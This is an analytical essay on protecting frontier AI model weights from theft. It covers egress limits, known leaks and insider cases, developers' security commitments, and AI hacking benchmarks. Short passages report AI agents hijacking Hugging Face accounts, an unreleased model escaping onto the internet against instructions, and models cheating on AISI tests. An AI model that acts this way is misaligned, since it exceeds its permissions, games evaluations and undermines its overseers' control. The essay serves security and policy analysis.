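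Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves. One, extra training to make a model harder to compress, increased the difficulty by only 3 to 10 per cent. If that means a file up to 10 per cent larger, it would add at most a day and a half to a fifteen-day theft.

Another idea was to rearrange the weights regularly in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen on Monday don't fit pieces stolen on Tuesday. Greenblatt had also suggested this, since it takes very little computation. But a capable thief could undo it. In the experiments, this was easy for a single layer of a small model, though much harder for a whole model. A developer might use the technique to hinder thieves further, but shouldn't raise its egress limit because of it.

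The third defence, a forensic watermark, seems the most useful. It is a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the company stored that copy. Adding one to a single layer took about a tenth of a second on an AI chip. The pattern remained fully readable after a little further training, but nobody tested whether a thief could remove it on purpose. A watermark can't slow a theft, but it could show investigators which data centre the weights were stolen from and help prove whose model it was, which matters if a government wants to punish the thief. Investigators need the stolen weights to read the watermark. They could get them if someone posted the model online, but probably not if a foreign state kept it on its own machines.

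### What the limit leaves open

A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, so an egress limit does little if someone can walk out with a copy. Greenblatt sketched a building with thick concrete walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups of five who watch each other. Fewer visits would make this cheaper, and he thought maintenance might not require many. In a discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, its author considers what might happen if a state seized the whole data centre. If the chips destroyed themselves when someone opened them, an egress limit might give the owner time to retake the building. The author calls this speculative, and it also assumes that the attackers can't move the equipment.

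An insider who can change the limit could raise it from 100 kB to 1 GB a second and send the full file in 17 minutes. Greenblatt therefore wanted cables that physically can't carry data any faster than the limit, and several independent meters, some of them from different manufacturers, so that one tampered part couldn't hide the traffic. A fixed cable becomes less practical as a business grows, because each time the service gains customers, someone will have an honest reason to ask for a higher limit. A spy could make the same request. Requiring two people to approve each increase would help, as it does when staff move the weights.

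*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) says that limits on the rate of outgoing data work only if they apply to all outgoing connections from every place where the weights are stored. That includes backups. Encryption protects a backup only while the key stays secret. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs to get out only the key, which is a few dozen bytes, so the size of the weights no longer slows the theft.

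A limit on upload speed also slows the company's own transfers. At 100 kB a second, sending a new model from the site that trained it to the site that serves customers would take 116 days. The company could instead carry the model on encrypted disks, which it would have to guard, or open a faster connection, which it would have to close afterwards. If ten sites hold the same model and each can send 100 kB a second, together they can send 1 MB a second, enough to move the whole model out in 12 days. The company therefore needs to track the total sent from all its sites.

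A thief who stays hidden for 116 days still gets the whole file. How much it is worth by then depends partly on what rivals have built. Replacing the model more often would help only if the old and new weights were so different that pieces of one could not be usefully combined with pieces of the other.

Greenblatt also worried about a hacker who never takes the weights but secretly runs the model on the developer's chips. An egress limit barely affects this, because output such as malware or a few pages of dangerous instructions is tiny compared with the model. He thought this kind of misuse would probably be considerably less bad than losing the weights. The hacker has to keep using the developer's machines, and loses the model as soon as the developer finds out and shuts off access.

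## What has been stolen so far, and how well developers are protected now

Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading model's weights from its developer's servers. Outsiders have obtained weights that developers had already shared with other people, and employees and hackers have taken many documents.

### Weights that got out

The best-known leak, of Meta's LLaMA language models, involved no break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered the models' weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but never publicly identified the leaker. In July it published the next version, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to use. Every approved researcher had a full copy of LLaMA, so the security of Meta's own servers hardly mattered. If 1,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of leaking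 a file, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent.

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in much the same way in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted its weights online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. He took it lightly, suggesting that the poster might credit the company.

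Hackers broke into NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and images, in October 2022. The company confirmed a breach of its code repositories, and the files that soon circulated online included its software and image models. NovelAI had built those models on one that anyone could already download, so the thieves gained far less than they would have by stealing a frontier developer's models.

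The closest recent case is at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to get into customer accounts. The intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are passwords and keys that give access to other systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks blamed a well-known criminal group that works for money.

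Later that month, hackers attacked a cloud provider that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. Through the provider they reached the machines, ran their own program on them and accessed more customer data, including datasets. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that this breach involved tens of thousands of files. Fireworks hired the security company Palo Alto Networks to investigate, told the police and began cancelling the compromised credentials. It hasn't said who was behind the second breach.

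"Incomplete models" could mean half-trained weights, or pieces of a finished model that wouldn't run. These were customers' models, and nobody has suggested that a frontier developer's best model was among them. But the case shows that ordinary criminals can get close to weights through a host or a host's supplier. A company at SL3 should be able to stop such a group, and Fireworks, valued at $17.5 billion in July, could presumably have afforded to try to reach that level.

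### Documents and know-how

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The New York Times. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They told neither the public nor the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024, and only because insiders had told the newspaper about it.

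Criminals have also stolen code from companies that AI developers depend on. In 2022 a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords from the chip maker Nvidia, and some source code from Microsoft. Jeffrey Ladish says the group got its initial access entirely by deceiving people, without any zero-days or advanced tools.

The fullest public record concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account. They described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.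 The files would help someone build the infrastructure to train models, but none of the accounts of the case mentions model weights.

A Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered Ding the job of chief technology officer a few months after he began copying. In 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He circulated a document which said that the company had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it" (quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). He also applied to a Chinese government programme that recruits technical talent. While he was in China, a colleague used his badge at Google's office to make it look as if he was at work.

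Google took about 19 months to catch Ding. According to the original indictment, he had pasted the contents of Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which got around the company's monitoring. Google noticed a further upload in December 2023, and Ding assured its investigator that he had only wanted a record of his work. A few weeks later the company learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads. Google caught him partly because he had advertised himself in public, which a trained spy would not have done.

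A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that the evidence couldn't prove that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

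The case casts doubt on whether punishment will deter thieves. Prosecutors knew the thief's name, had his files and could show his dealings in China, but they still couldn't sustain the charge of helping a foreign government. Proving who ordered a remote hack would usually be harder. But sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction, so a government can penalise the companies that stood to gain even when it can't convict anyone of spying for them.

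Some alleged thefts don't involve a foreign country. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before he left for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. A rival developer would have little use for stolen weights because it couldn't admit to having them, but it could easily use a new employee's know-how, which is hard to trace.

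### Use without theft

People can also misuse a model without taking its weights or any documents. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass for a busy customer. The alleged purpose was distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Defences against copying the weights would not have prevented this, because distillation doesn't require access to them.

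### What the silence shows

Ladish said in 2024 that he expected states had already stolen model weights or other crucial secrets, but he offered no specific case. The lack of public cases doesn't settle whether he was right, and how reassuring it is depends on how often each kind of theft would become public.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten thefts of weights by a state becomes public within a few years. If states had carried out five such thefts, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the public had heard of none. Someone who initially thought no thefts and five thefts were equally likely should therefore lower the chance of five from 50 to about 37 per cent. Thefts by criminals are more likely to become public, because criminals usually make money by selling what they steal or threatening to publish it. If eight in ten of their thefts became public, the chance of hearing nothing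 about five would be 0.03 per cent. The lack of reported thefts is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals haven't been repeatedly stealing weights from the leading developers, but it is only weak evidence that intelligence services haven't.

The one-in-ten figure could be too high or too low, but recent experience suggests that developers miss a lot. In May 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) hijacked two accounts at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, and probed the site for weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed part of this in August. An independent researcher in Germany later found the wider probing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. A company that misses unusual activity by its own software could presumably also miss an experienced spy.

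A company that knows about an incident may not disclose it quickly. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose another incident, in which an unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its test results publicly. A theft of weights would be more embarrassing than either incident, and police might ask the company to keep quiet while they investigated.

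Chinese developers' use of 24,000 fake accounts to access Claude is weak, indirect evidence that they don't have the weights of the best American models. A company running its own copy of Claude would not need the accounts, but an intelligence service might have stolen a model and kept it for its own hackers and analysts.

### Questions from Congress

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their model weights illegally, and for details of the security meant to prevent it. He argued that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could immediately erase the American lead.

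Alper reported the letters for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* and noted that few cases of stolen weights are known. The companies didn't immediately respond to her, and no answer appears to have become public since. A full answer would be more useful than anything outsiders have now, because the public record leaves out failed attempts. But it could only cover attempts that the companies noticed.

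Before Khanna asked, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent nine companies a letter in April asking whether they could prevent Chinese thieves from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of reporting threats to the government, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reported that the senators also asked how each company vets its staff, how many Chinese nationals it employs and how many of those have privileged access. Counting nationalities is a crude way to measure insider risk. The spies Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen were both American citizens, and states can threaten or bribe people of any nationality.

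In August, Senator Banks's office (2026) published further questions, including how hard it would be for China to steal companies' most powerful unannounced models. Those models may be the most attractive targets, since a thief would get them before any customer did.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology and should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn that a company is a foreign service's top target, which the company can't easily find out itself, but this does little to protect the company if nobody at the agency is assigned to warn it.

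### What developers promise

The large developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their models. The table lists the security commitments in the five companies' frameworks as of 2025.

| Developer | What it committed to | Attackers it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Protection from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most insiders, in force since May 2025 | States that specifically target the company, and sophisticated insiders |
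| OpenAI | Security controls that match a model's danger: before release at its "High" level, and already during development at "Critical" | None named |
| Google DeepMind | RAND levels 2 to 4, recommended for different dangerous capabilities | At level 2, professional criminals and all serious state operations |
| Meta | For its most dangerous models, protection "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" | None named |
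| xAI | Enough security to stop "a motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication |

None of the five companies promised SL5. Anthropic is the most explicit about what its promise excludes, which makes the promise easier to judge than Meta's. Anthropic doesn't claim to stop a targeted state operation, so others can plan for one. Meta's wording would be compatible with almost any level of security, because Meta decides what is commercially practicable.

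Google recommended level 2 for models that could give poorly resourced people serious help with a biological or chemical weapon. It accepted that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, but reasoned that the people who would gain most from it are unlikely to be able to steal it. This seems right about a lone fanatic, but it overlooks that a crime syndicate could get past level 2 first and sell or publish copies. The fanatic would then need no hacking skills. Whether level 2 is enough therefore depends on how likely capable thieves are to pass a model on.

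Google recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers. Anyone with enough chips could use such a model to develop still more powerful ones, perhaps faster than others could prepare defences. But Google presented this as a recommendation for all frontier developers, and said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other developers did. It argued that strict security slows innovation, and that one company's precautions achieve much less if a thief can get an equivalent model elsewhere.

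This turns Karnofsky's point about ten similar companies into policy. It is a reasonable argument for a rule that binds everybody, but it offers less reassurance about what Google will do without one, because a rival can make the same argument about Google. If each company waits for the others, they could all stay below level 4 even though each would prefer that they all reach it.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy separated what the company will do by itself from the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Karnofsky admitted that the company can't soon keep out state-backed programmes, which is consistent with the exclusions it had already published. So dropping the implied commitment to pause changes what happens after a failure more than which thieves Anthropic claims to stop.

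Other changes in 2026 followed incidents in which the companies' own models attacked outsiders. On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted cyber tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it improved its safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its model GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. In September it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber abilities, and let only a small group of testers use those abilities in full.

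These steps were mainly meant to contain models. Some should also hinder thieves, since it's harder to steal weights from a network that a model can't get out of. But restricting which customers may use Astra's full abilities only works while only OpenAI holds the weights. A thief could remove the restriction, which is a reason to protect Astra much better than earlier models.

### Estimates from outside

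No independent body has published a test of where any frontier developer's security falls on RAND's scale. The best-known estimates come from two people who know the field.

Ladish said in February 2024 that most developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. He called this an informed guess; he had worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and was now judging the companies from outside. He thought they were fairly safe from opportunistic attackers, not fully safe from well-resourced criminals, and not safe from even a moderate effort by a state.

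In May 2025, Thiergart estimated from her contact with the companies that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some companies were still much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own computers, including laptops. That is hard to reconcile with SL3's limits on staff access.

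The two estimates, made 15 months apart, are almost the same. Developers may have improved very little in that time. More likely, two people working from impressions can't detect a change of half a level, especially when the companies differ so much. Neither Ladish nor Thiergart published a list of each company's security measures, so nobody can check their conclusions. Both also had a reason to sound worried, since they were asking their audiences to do more about the problem.

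*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Others can check the scoring, because the paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, but it assesses the published frameworks rather than how well the companies are protected from theft. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. On the part that covers measures to reduce risk, including protection from theft, the median was 21 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall.

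The scores rate written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge may not match practice. A company could score well and still leave its weights on a laptop, or have excellent security and write nothing about it because the details might help a thief. The scores are more useful for judging whether outsiders could hold a company to its word, and here the findings are discouraging. Many frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry at once.

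All of these estimates predate the changes of 2026, and companies can do a lot of security work in a year. The best recent evidence about a leading company is probably Karnofsky's statement in February, because he works at Anthropic and the statement was against its interest. It is consistent with Anthropic being anywhere from SL2 to SL4. A better estimate would require outside testers to try to steal a model using the methods of a particular class of attacker, and to publish how far they got.

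### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the most direct legal duty, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which asks them to state which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised copying or changes, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a similar published plan and gives developers less time to report a serious incident. Neither state sets a minimum level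 of security. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project told Transformer that nothing in these laws requires the companies' practices "to meet any minimum bar for quality". Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but only of whether a company follows its plan, not of the plan's quality.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A government that secretly copied a model to speed up its own research would probably cause neither. A developer that discovered such a theft could tell the FBI or its customers, but it wouldn't have to tell California.

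## Whether AI hacking tools favour thieves or defenders

When RAND's experts rated attackers for the 2024 study, AI could give hackers very little help. The best models that spring could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests new models. In December 2026, AISI reported that a model had taken control of a hardened test network in all 12 of its attempts, typically for less than $200. If criminals can buy skills that only states had in 2024, security that used to stop them may no longer work. But developers can use the same models to repair their own systems, and they get the newest ones first.

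### How good the models have become

AISI tests hacking partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially withheld from the public, was the first model to finish it. A newer range, Zero Energy, has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

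The table combines AISI's April results, its later results from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the Zero Energy results reported in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
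| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Attempts that failed to finish The Last Ones still completed many of its 32 steps. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

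AISI took five months to build Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). If the model's true success rate on that network were only 80 per cent, it would have about a 7 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

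AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which would mean nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to say by how much, because the test has only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, which also makes the models look weaker than they are.

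### What a test network leaves out

The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. So the 12 successes are weak evidence of how often a model would get in from the internet.

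The agents' goal was also narrower than stealing a model. They had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. A thief would still have to find the weights in a much larger, constantly changing network and then get terabytes of data out. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, Help Net Security reports.

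Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* has better evidence about real products. The testing company worked with OpenAI and gave GPT-6 Astra current software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the hardest group. In tests of evading detection, the two models scored almost the same, 52 and 51 per cent, which is encouraging for a developer with good alarms. But those tests were part of a set of only 22 tasks, so a few different tasks could have changed the result.

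Alarm systems also vary a lot in how much they detect. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes models attacking a copy of the institute's own research platform. One basic commercial alarm system flagged none of their activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials.

Test scores can also be too high because models cheat. The Decoder reports that five frontier models took shortcuts or broke the rules in 8 to 14 per cent of AISI's test runs. A real thief has no rules to follow, so cheating inflates the score only if the shortcut wouldn't exist in a real network.

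Real attacks show that AI hacking skills carry over at least partly from the laboratory. In September 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). In 2026, AI developers' own agents also broke into outside organisations' systems during tests.

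Criminals now have ready-made AI hacking tools. ARTEX, a free program released in July 2026 for testing a network's security, directs AI models through an attack with little human help. The FBI warned in November that people with minimal expertise were using it for sophisticated attacks, some of which gained privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX generates a lot of detectable activity but leaves defenders little time to react, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Reports can overstate its reach. A widely repeated figure of 2,250 affected customers in one campaign counts attempts to sign in, not confirmed breaches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*.

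### What defenders have found and fixed

The clearest gain for defenders is at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The AI model Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, 180 of them rated high severity. Some of the bugs Mozilla's AI tools found had been in the code for 15 or 20 years.

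The new model doesn't explain the whole jump. Mozilla's breakdown implies that Mythos Preview found about 310 of the 423 bugs. The other 115 or so are still more than four times a typical month's total in 2025. Mozilla's engineers had spent months building software that makes a model write and run a test for each suspected bug, which removes most false reports. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported in March that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown flaws in open-source projects, including 22 security flaws in Firefox.

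An attacker usually has to combine several high-severity bugs to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each website's code in a confined process. Mozilla also found that models repeatedly tried one way of escaping this confinement but failed because an earlier design change had ruled out that whole kind of attack. This may be a more useful lesson for AI developers than the 423 fixes. Developers who find bugs one at a time don't know how many remain, but a design that makes a whole class of bugs harmless also protects against those nobody has found.

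AISI's test on its own research platform is closer to an AI developer's situation. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access, which a bribed employee or a hacker with a stolen laptop would also have. One of them combined five steps to reach other users' work and data, without any of those users doing anything. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this attack, which cost less than £150 to find. The whole project used less than £1,000 of AI services. Asking a model to read the source code was the cheapest method to set up, but it produced so many exaggerated warnings that it took the most staff time.

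Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). That would follow if serious flaws were running out, but it's too early to tell whether they are. Mozilla says it hasn't found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, and in a later test by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a new flaw in part of a common but unnamed browser. Irregular had turned off the browser's confinement, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

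### Who acts first

AI tools that make security flaws easier to find help whoever uses them first. Defenders who find a flaw first can fix it for everyone before a thief exploits it. Otherwise, a thief can keep using the flaw until someone else finds it. AI developers have an unusual advantage because they can use a new model to search their own systems for flaws for weeks or months before anyone outside has access to it.

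How long that advantage lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which have few safeguards that a thief can't remove. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in mid-2026 that the best of them were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. They are also cheap. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 but about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a less capable open-weight model. Haigh expects open-weight models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. A state with its own unreleased frontier model might have such abilities sooner.

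Having the model first helps only if the developer can finish the repairs in time. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, and many of AI companies' software suppliers are far smaller. The developer can't always repair a supplier's product itself, and once the supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw. In an interview with BCS, the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use was already shrinking and that AI would very probably shorten it further. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days.

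A developer that searches its systems first can still miss flaws. Suppose the systems contain 50 flaws that a thief could use, and the developer's model has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. On average, five will remain. A thief's equally good model will find four or five of those if it searches independently, but it may find none if both models tend to find the same flaws. Two similar models probably do find many of the same flaws, but nobody seems to have measured how many. The thief may also return a year later with a better model, so the developer has to search again whenever models improve.

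*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues for deliberately giving defenders better or earlier access to AI tools than attackers. OpenAI does a version of this by restricting Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group. In OpenAI's tests, the public version refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of working, 30 attempts would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. Refusals therefore need to be backed by account monitoring that can detect repeated attempts before one succeeds.

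### What this does to RAND's attacker classes

RAND defines its classes by people, money, time and skill, so AI can change what a class can do without changing who belongs to it. A rough calculation from the scores in RAND's study shows where this matters. It uses the midpoint of each probability range and assumes that the steps are independent. In one route to the weights, the thief uses only computers to trick an employee into giving access, exploit an unknown software flaw and find a less protected copy. The other route requires getting an agent hired and past the locks and guards.

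| Chance of completing the route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through computers | 2% | 6% | 32% | 73% | 73% |
| Through people and doors | 1% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 81% |

These figures show the pattern, but they are for an average technology company in 2024, not a frontier developer, and they exclude the work of getting the file out. If AI gives a criminal syndicate (OC3) the computer skills of a state's routine operation (OC4), its chance of success by the first route rises from 32 to 73 per cent. If AI gives a lone professional hacker (OC2) the skills of a syndicate, that chance rises from 6 to 32 per cent. The second change may matter more, because there are many more such hackers. These skills don't make either attacker better at placing a spy, and a bug-hunting model can't stop an employee from taking a bribe.

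Money is no longer much of an obstacle. RAND's OC2 attacker has up to $10,000, enough for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. That attacker would still need a version of the model without safeguards, a way into the network and some idea of what to do there. How much AI helps such people is uncertain. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), which describes a study for AISI, reports a significant gap in knowledge about how the risk differs between attackers, particularly those below expert level.

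A developer that met RAND's benchmark for SL3 in 2024 and has changed nothing since may therefore no longer keep out the criminal syndicates that SL3 is meant to stop. But if the developer uses its own models to find enough flaws first, and so cuts a syndicate's chance of completing the second step from 90 to 30 per cent, the syndicate's chance of completing the whole computer route falls from 73 to 24 per cent, which is lower than before AI helped either side.

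Hardware limits, isolation and two-person approval become more valuable as AI makes software easier to break, provided that an attacker can't change them through software. A break-in that once took months may now take 15 hours, but a strict limit on outgoing data, built into hardware, would still make the thief wait days or months for the model's weights. Defenders would then have most of their time to catch the thief after the break-in.

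AI changes the software route less for the strongest states, because RAND already gave them its top score on all three of those steps. But it may let them try more often. If AI does 80 per cent of the work and a state is limited by its supply of skilled hackers, the same staff could run five times as many operations. A state that could mount five top-priority operations a year might then be able to run enough to target all ten developers in the earlier example. Placing agents would still take years, so most of the extra operations would be ones that don't depend on a spy.

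## What a delayed theft is worth when rivals have other routes

A strict limit on outgoing data might make a thief wait four months for a model's weights. By then, the thief may be able to download an equally good model for free. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a developer's model, or copy the developer's ideas. Guarding the weights still has some value, but these other routes limit what a delay can achieve, because it can deprive thieves of at most the head start the theft would have given them.

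### How far behind the free models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on an index that combines many standard tests. On this index, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The same method had given a lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025.

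The four-month estimate rests on a lenient definition of catching up. The researchers counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of repeated resamplings of the test data. When they required it to have the higher score outright, the lag was six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise for.

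Others have measured the lag differently. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test of one leading open model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Mozilla used the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model with older closed ones on the day its weights appear, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later result for hacking alone.

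| Who measured it | What they tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Broad index | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026 (Digital Watch) | Broad measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, data to September 2026 (Tom's Hardware) | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
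| Raschka, data to December 2026 (HeadTopics) | Broad index, on the open model's release day | Roughly 2 to 6 months |

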